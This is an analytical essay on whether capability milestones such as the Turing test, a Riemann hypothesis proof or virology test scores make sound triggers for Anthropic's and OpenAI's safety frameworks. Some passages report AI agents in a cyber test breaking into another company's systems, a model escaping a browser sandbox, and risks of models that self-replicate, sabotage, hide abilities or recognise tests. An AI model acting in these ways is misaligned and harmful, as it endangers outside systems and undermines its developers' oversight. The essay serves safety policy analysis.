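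Chollet wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This test has no fixed pass mark and avoids the usual problem with a single benchmark, but as a trigger for safety commitments it would go off late, because a system could be dangerous while still failing at a few easy tasks.

### The Turing test with a better control

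Eugene Goostman's contest had a loose pass mark and 30 judges. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much more careful version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They registered their plan in advance, recruited both university students and online workers, and ran about a thousand games. In each game, a judge messaged a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. A system that judges could not tell from a human would win about half the time.

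Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, considerably more often than they picked the real human. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. The researchers also included ELIZA to check whether the judges were paying attention. Judges picked it in 23% of its games, slightly more than GPT-4o's 21%.

The 73% win rate depended heavily on the prompt. Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without that instruction, the same model won only 36% of the time. This is a clear example of elicitation, because one paragraph of text doubled the result. The prompt also resembles Goostman's disguise as a teenager, since a shy young person has an excuse for saying little.

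GPT-4.5 met the standard that Goostman had missed, but only for short chats. The judges made small talk in most games. The study is very good evidence that a model can pass for a person with a stranger for five minutes, which matters for fraud. It is weaker evidence of general intelligence, and evidence of GPT-4.5's other abilities comes from other tests.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians use those points to estimate how often prime numbers occur.

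Three months earlier, an unreleased research version of Claude had tried to solve the problem and failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that the attempt still produced an advance on a related problem. Claude raised the proven minimum for the share of the zeros that obey the hypothesis.

Alpöge and Claude made the successful attempt together. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Alpöge's account, with a timeline that runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He says he has little mastery of the branch of number theory that the later steps rely on.

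The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written programs checked the logic. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further check of all 175,187 files, also without errors.

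This is a close to ideal test of mathematical ability. Nobody had an answer that could have leaked into the training data, and the marking left no room for a lenient judge. It has none of the flaws of Goostman's contest or the Winograd challenge. But chess was an excellent test too, and winning at it didn't require general intelligence. The certification establishes that the theorem is true and the proof valid, but it can't establish what else Claude can do.

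Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, sees the proof as an alarm. He calls the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. After earlier successes, he says, one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything with a definite test, including some of the work of improving AI. He compares the situation to a company having produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade, by a process that may well enrich it further.

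Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, takes this possibility seriously but also raises the opposite one, that the ability needed for the proof might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. In that case, models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Naming a milestone in advance prevents cherry-picking, but Hofstadter named chess in advance and was wrong about what it required. Yudkowsky's point about methods is better because it doesn't depend on the proof needing broad intelligence. AlphaGo could only play Go, but AlphaProof later used the same training method. That argument applies most strongly to tasks whose results can be clearly scored. Some AI research fits that description, such as making a program run faster, but other parts don't, such as choosing which question to study.

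There is also good evidence of breadth within mathematics. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results by OpenAI's Astra model in six areas, from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who saw Claude's August result as a sign that AI could do interesting research and not merely solve the problems people gave it. In September, an AI system solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, which one mathematician compared to Deep Blue's match with Kasparov, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. The comparison fits the importance of the event better than the type of system, since Deep Blue couldn't explain its moves.

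If a company had promised stronger safeguards "once an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis", it would now face an argument about whether Alpöge's guidance disqualifies the result. The answer should depend on the harm the trigger is meant to address. His guidance matters much more if the trigger is about AI acting alone than if it is about misuse, where the concern is a skilled person working with the model.

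The company would also have had very little time to prepare. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Williams also reports that a panel of experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, the group of million-dollar problems that includes this one, would be solved by the end of 2026. The Metaculus forecast just before the announcement was about 2035, although Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date.

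### Asking one system to pass four tests

One remedy for narrow passes is to require several very different ones from the same system. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set a question of this kind on Metaculus. It asks for a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- reliably pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot contest that has since ended;
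- get at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, such as WinoGrande;
- reach the 75th percentile of students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

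The system must also be "unified", meaning that it should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs, one per test. Such a bundle was a practical concern in January 2020 because RoBERTa had passed 90% on the original Winograd items two months earlier.

The earlier invented numbers show why several tests might help. They had 100 dangerous systems and 900 harmless ones, and a test that 95% of the dangerous and 20% of the harmless systems pass. Suppose that there are four such tests and that the results are independent. All four are passed by 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the dangerous systems and 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the harmless ones, so the chance that a system which passes everything is dangerous becomes

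81.5 / (81.5 + 1.4) ≈ 98%.

With one test it was 35%. But the share of dangerous systems that the trigger misses rises from 5% to about 19%, because failing any one of the four tests is enough to prevent it from firing. The assumption that the tests are independent is also doubtful. A developer could train one network on all four tasks, which would satisfy the unity requirement without making the system good at a fifth task. Defenders of the question reply that the tasks are so different that any system able to do them all would almost have to be general. That is plausible if nobody trains specifically for the tests, but the requirement can't guarantee that the system is general.

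In February 2026 the business-school professor Ethan Mollick said that three of the four criteria had been met and only the Atari game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd challenge to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, but the question requires a single system to meet all the criteria. Newer models could probably pass all three tests. Someone still has to run them on the same system.

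The Turing criterion is less settled than Mollick's count implies. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which somebody tries to make the system fail. A five-minute chat with a student is a much easier test. The contest no longer runs, so nobody can award the prize. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025. A trigger that relies on an outside contest can likewise become impossible to judge if the contest ends.

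The main Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI was still open in 2026. Its median forecast was 11 December 2026 in December 2024 and 17 October 2027 by October 2025, and forecasts made in 2026 included 23 June 2028 and 3 September 2027. The expected date moved later even though general models reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad and began producing original mathematics over the same period. Some of that shift may come from forecasters who never updated. Much of it probably comes from the question's wording, which includes a video game from 1984 that a company with a model that does research has little reason to spend effort on.

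### Out of date, or true in a weaker form?

One can read these cases as evidence that the old lesson no longer holds. Specialists used to build a machine for each milestone, and the machine could do nothing else. Now a company trains one model, and people find that it can pass mathematics exams, imitate a stranger and write software. A system that passes a test is therefore more likely to have other powerful abilities, including some that nobody has tested, so the base rate in the earlier arithmetic has risen. On this reading, it would be a mistake to dismiss a result in 2026 because Deep Blue's win in 1997 was harmless.

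The other reading is that a weaker version of the lesson still holds, because passing one test doesn't establish a different ability. o3 solved puzzles that no earlier language model had solved but failed some that people find trivial. GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than real people were when it had the right prompt, and less often without it. These models are general, but their abilities are uneven, which can also keep them from setting off a trigger.

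The weaker version fits the evidence better. People know that Claude is general because they use it for many kinds of work, and they would know this even if it had never worked on the Riemann hypothesis. The ARC contest entries show that narrow programs built for the purpose can still match a general model's score. For a safety trigger, a famous pass by a general model is a good reason to test soon for the dangerous ability itself. A proof in number theory doesn't show whether the model can coach a novice through making a weapon or replace a human AI researcher.

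## What do current safety frameworks require before a trigger fires?

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly define their triggers by what a model would let somebody do, or by how far people already depend on it, so a famous proof or a gold medal would not set one off. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical level for each. The text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying its thresholds in September 2026.

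The two lists only partly overlap. Anthropic's has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help hackers would set off a trigger at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025 because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also tracks a danger only if it can measure the relevant ability. Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information, which is partly why OpenAI put them on a list for further research that has no High or Critical levels.

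### What the wording requires

The triggers fall into six kinds, which differ in how broad a system has to be.

| What has to be true of the system | Example | Must it be general? | What would literally satisfy the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scores above a set mark | OpenAI: "indicative thresholds" for automated tests | No | A high score, though this only starts a review |
| It gives an attacker extra help | Anthropic: "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Not by the wording | Any AI tool that makes a weapon much easier to produce and use |
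| It does something dangerous alone | OpenAI, cyber Critical: working exploits "without human intervention" | No | A program that can only find and exploit software flaws |
| It replaces scarce experts | Anthropic: "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Only within one field | A system that supplies whatever expertise a capable team lacks |
| It has a large effect | OpenAI, self-improvement Critical: a new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time" | No | Any system that causes such a speed-up for several months |
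| People depend on it | Anthropic: "highly relied on", with access to sensitive assets | Moderately | A fairly capable model with wide access inside an AI company |

Few frameworks still treat a test score alone as a trigger. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and sets a cutoff score for each test in advance. Passing the cutoff suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff can then order slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model, and OpenAI bases its final decision on all the evidence.

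Anthropic started with more fixed rules and later dropped them. Its first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it concluded that the abilities it originally described didn't call for the stronger safeguards. The same revision stopped naming tests in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or fire too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

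The old rules had not guaranteed good testing either. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Another set of tests wasn't designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. The affirmative case had one clear advantage over a pass mark, because a company that couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous would fail to make the case and would have to apply the safeguards. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to discuss in its regular Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, which makes it less clear what should happen when the company doesn't know.

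### Help, and compared with what?

A trigger based on how much extra help a model gives needs a baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to make a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The baseline for Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed dates matter because if the baseline were whatever is available today, each new model would add only a little to the previous one, and a series of small steps could take novices all the way to a weapon without the trigger firing.

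Anthropic's threshold for known kinds of weapon covers systems that could "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic doesn't state a baseline or say how much help counts as significant.

The threshold for new kinds of weapon is more precise, because Anthropic rewrote it in May 2026 to fit the feared harm better. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI, that team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design and deploy a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model meets the threshold if it can take the specialist's place. This wording doesn't require broad intelligence, but it covers the whole process from design to release. Whether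 a specialised design program would count depends on how much of the remaining work the team could do without a specialist.

A model can also meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology in two ways. It might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it might, when connected to laboratory equipment, complete the full process of making a biological threat without human intervention. A design tool could conceivably do the first, but the second also requires planning and troubleshooting.

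### Effects and dependence

An observed effect is hard to fake by training a model for a test. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is met if a model causes a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks). The pace would have to last for several months. OpenAI rightly calls this a lagging indicator, because the fast progress that the safeguards were meant to prepare for would already have been under way for months. The framework therefore offers an earlier alternative, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is much harder to define.

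Anthropic's automated-research threshold can also be met in two ways. AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could double the pace of AI progress. Under this threshold, the company may act on an acceleration it expects as well as one it observes, and in November 2026 it acted on an expected one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that says Anthropic had met the threshold based on expected future models, not its current ones.

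The threshold for high-stakes settings is unusual because it depends on how people use a model. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and deceiving people. The system must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained and assessed for safety. A model could meet the threshold at one company but not at another that gives it less access. The Frontier Model Forum's complaint that capability thresholds leave out how people use a system therefore doesn't apply to this one.

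### Which systems are covered

Each policy applies only to the company's own systems. If a university or a small firm released a dangerous biological design program, the program could meet Anthropic's threshold as worded without requiring anyone to act.

OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. Its examples are every frontier model intended for outside users, any agent that substantially advances the state of the art (even if only staff use it), and smaller models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. A change in how OpenAI offers a model also counts, so releasing the weights could require a new assessment even though the model itself is the same. These criteria do not exclude narrow systems, but none of the examples is a specialised scientific tool. OpenAI refers ambiguous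 cases to an internal committee.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all its publicly deployed models, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Such a model could therefore be in use for weeks before outsiders learn of its risks.

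### Who decides

At OpenAI, senior staff on the Safety Advisory Group review the test results and recommend what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. At Anthropic, specialists write a risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of carrying out the policy) make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company. The board and the Trust must approve the assessment only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers.

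The people who decide whether a trigger has fired therefore work for the company that would bear the burden. Both policies partly guard against this conflict of interest. OpenAI's staff can request a summary of the results and recommendations. Anthropic must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, and it promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. It must also commission an outside review if a significantly redacted report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot overrule the company.

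Experts with good access can agree about the danger from a model and still reach different conclusions about a trigger. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR, which had seen a private version of the report and other confidential data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

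Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, also shows how far these decisions have moved from reading off a test score. Its chapter on misalignment builds an argument from eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely. The chapter also lists reasons the argument could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. An argument like this can use evidence that no single test would capture, but it gives outsiders many more points to dispute and no simple way to settle the matter.

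### OpenAI's first Critical model

When a model reaches OpenAI's High level, the company must have adequate safeguards before deploying it and suitable security during development. The Critical level also requires safeguards during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those should be, as the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. The framework instead required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

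OpenAI first had to act on that instruction in August 2026. On the 7th, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments. It listed stricter security controls and paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

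This was a sensible way to use a trigger, because the company acted on the possibility of danger and gathered better evidence afterwards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, presents that evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it chained exploits to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

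OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The published examples cover only a browser and an operating system, so they don't literally satisfy this part of the definition, although OpenAI may have had further evidence. The definition can also be met through new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI declared the threshold met on all the evidence together. That was probably the right decision, because applying the definition literally would have meant waiting while the model broke into more systems.

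OpenAI's response was milder than the word "halt" suggests, because the company announced its stricter controls at the same time as its suspicion about Astra, and work that met the controls could continue. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. But the two-week pause followed a separate incident that did not involve Astra, in which AI agents running a cyber test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the trigger and how much from the break-in.

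OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of saved versions of Astra, monitoring of everything it does and an alignment test that it must pass before internal use. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and on 18 August many Astra workloads were still waiting for secure environments. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, formally declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI already considered the safeguards sufficient when it declared Astra Critical, so the declaration itself delayed very little.

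### Anthropic separates its plans from its advice

Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to a plain promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, the original consequence was that the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before a model reached the next level.

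Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed, for each threshold, both what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, test systematically for misalignment, improve its attempts to break its own safeguards, and produce reports with outside review.

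Most of these are actions the company can take, whereas the recommendation is about how much risk remains afterwards. Anthropic could therefore complete its whole plan and still fall short of the recommendation. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one part of the plan in October 2026, about three months early, when it met its goal of matching the participants in its public bug bounty at finding ways past its biological weapons safeguards. That is useful progress, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would stop a state.

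The policy also specifies when Anthropic will delay development. It commits to this in two situations, both of which concern models that have crossed the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
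- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In a third situation, where a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up but not necessarily to delay.

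Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which may well happen. They also don't apply if Anthropic lacks good evidence about its competitors, which it concedes will often be the case. And neither commitment would require a delay for a model that could help design a new biological weapon but couldn't automate research. In that case, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

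### Is the change justified?

Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Keeping a promise to pause regardless of what others do could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy, but looked likely enough to prepare for. The pressure not to declare a threshold met, which Karnofsky describes, is a further reason for the change.

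These are serious arguments, but they support an exception for when rivals are careless better than they support removing the general rule. OpenAI's framework has such an exception, which lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. When the facts about competitors are unclear, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, whereas Anthropic's policy does not oblige it to delay.

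The change also weakens the political bargain behind these commitments, because a worried observer now has to predict both what a model will be able to do and what Anthropic will know about its rivals at the time. In exchange, Anthropic must disclose when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as risky, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead.

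The company can still choose to pause, and version 3.4 says it would "strongly consider" doing so in situations that the commitments don't cover. On 30 November 2026, twenty days after the filing about automated research, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The timing alone doesn't show that the threshold caused the pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and proposes laws requiring testing, outside evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of AI development. It also rejects stopping development altogether as infeasible and undesirable.

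Pausing general release protects the public from misuse of the newest models, but it does much less to reduce the risk from a misaligned model used inside the company, where Anthropic expects its high-stakes threshold to apply first.

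## Can a narrow system set off a trigger?

A system can set off a trigger without being the kind of system the trigger was meant to catch, for three reasons. It may pass the proxy test without having the dangerous ability. It may have only one skill, which happens to be enough to cause the harm. Or it may have the ability the trigger describes, but that ability may be less dangerous than people thought when they wrote the trigger. If one skill is enough to cause the harm, the company still needs its safeguards. In the other two cases, the company may have good grounds to discount the trigger, but a company that simply didn't want to act would give the same reasons.

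### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

In early 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. It has 322 questions, according to eWeek, many of which depend on images or practical knowledge usually learned by working in a laboratory. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must mark all the true ones, so a random guess is right less than 7% of the time.

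*AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to their fields. Justen (2025) found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that the best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025.

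Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider this test much more informative than the two other public biology tests that companies use most, because it covers practical know-how. Like Karnofsky, they still think only a low score is easy to interpret. Beam, a language model, scored high, and its developers' *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to support misuse from start to finish.

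Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps a beginner in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly chose 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus. They received only safety and AI training. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

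Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the study's main measure. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full analysis.

With so few successes, the result is fragile. Two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose that someone had thought it equally likely beforehand that AI doubled the odds or made no difference. The trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time, and it would find nothing significant about 95% of the time if AI made no difference. Going only by the lack of a significant result, this person's belief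 in a doubling should fall from 50% to

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%.

The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so someone who had thought a tripling 50% likely should now think it about 22% likely. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. The researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, added afterwards, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. But the trial provided the laboratory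 and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used many of the same models but set only tasks done on a computer. Their 57 novices were about four times as accurate with AI as without it, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had the internet but no AI.

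Beginners could therefore get useful answers from these models, but most of that advantage disappeared in the laboratory. This was probably partly because some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text, since both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Errors by the models also contributed. They often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and a beginner may not notice. Even in the computer study, the models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them.

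If a company had set its biology trigger at "outscores expert virologists", o3 would have set it off in 2025. This would probably have been a false alarm about novices. We can't tell from the trial whether it would also have been a false alarm about trained biologists, who are better placed to spot a wrong answer and ask the right follow-up question. One of the trial's authors points out in a post for METR (2026) that the trial directly addresses only the threat from novices, and that studies of expert teams will be much harder to run.

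Written tests still have a use. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the virology test, defends them. Apart from the value of a low score, its main argument is that they are cheap to repeat for every new model. METR puts the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and the virology test at an estimated $0.4 million, but time is a bigger obstacle than price, since four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. SecureBio suggests using the records of such trials to find out which written questions predict success in the laboratory. Testers could then put those questions to each new model, and a high score would be better evidence of practical ability than it is now.

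Most AI benchmarks have much weaker foundations than the virology test. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Almost all had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, only 53% came with evidence of validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

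The reviewers recommend defining the ability precisely, measuring its parts separately, and checking that unrelated demands, such as a strict answer format, don't affect the score. Their figures cover published academic benchmarks, not companies' private weapons tests. They also count design flaws rather than how often harmless systems pass, so the earlier calculation still lacks that rate.

### Biological design programs

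Biological design programs are the clearest example of narrow systems that might set off a trigger for good reason. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, and ESM3 generates new proteins. Ho and Berg mention, as a possibility, the argument that language models mainly spread existing abilities to more people, while design programs have a greater effect on how bad the worst attack could be.

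The tests that companies rely on wouldn't help here. A program that accepts only molecular sequences can't take the virology test, so it would never get a score that could set off a trigger.

The wording of the thresholds also varies between companies. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collects the biology thresholds that six companies had in May 2025. Amazon's required "expert-level, interactive instruction", which a design program can't give. Google DeepMind's was about helping people with few resources follow scientific protocols. Microsoft's High level included a meaningful improvement in an expert's ability to develop and deliver a new kind of weapon, which a design program might provide. The companies fully agreed only that it was important to measure help for people with little skill, for whom design programs probably matter least.

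All six companies wrote these thresholds for their own frontier models, so none of them would be obliged to respond to a dangerous design program from another laboratory. Even well-worded thresholds would miss that danger, because the commitments don't cover other laboratories' systems.

General models may also learn to operate design programs and explain the output to people with less training. The combination could cross a threshold that neither system crosses alone, and a company that tests its model without such tools would not find out. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI systems built for biology make fewer errors and that their trial's result may not hold for models with extra tools.

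### The replication trigger that became a checkpoint

Anthropic's 2023 trigger covered models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A model could have met it without any shortcut and still set off an alarm that the company would later have considered unnecessary. Anthropic turned the trigger into a checkpoint in October 2024, explaining that the original had been "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the possible threats. If a model reached the checkpoint, the company would do more testing and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards.

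Anthropic's later view that these abilities didn't call for the safeguards is plausible. A model that copies itself to another computer does little harm unless it can also avoid being shut down and go on to do something damaging. But the company's changelog doesn't describe which threats it had considered or what it had learned in the intervening year. A reader responding to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the change came without an explanation and that the company no longer committed to any particular action. The reader overlooked the short explanation in the changelog, but the second complaint is mostly fair, because more testing and faster preparation are much less than a duty to have the safeguards in place.

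In the same revision, however, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. It also defined the checkpoint in testable terms, as the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks without human help.

### Sound discount or excuse?

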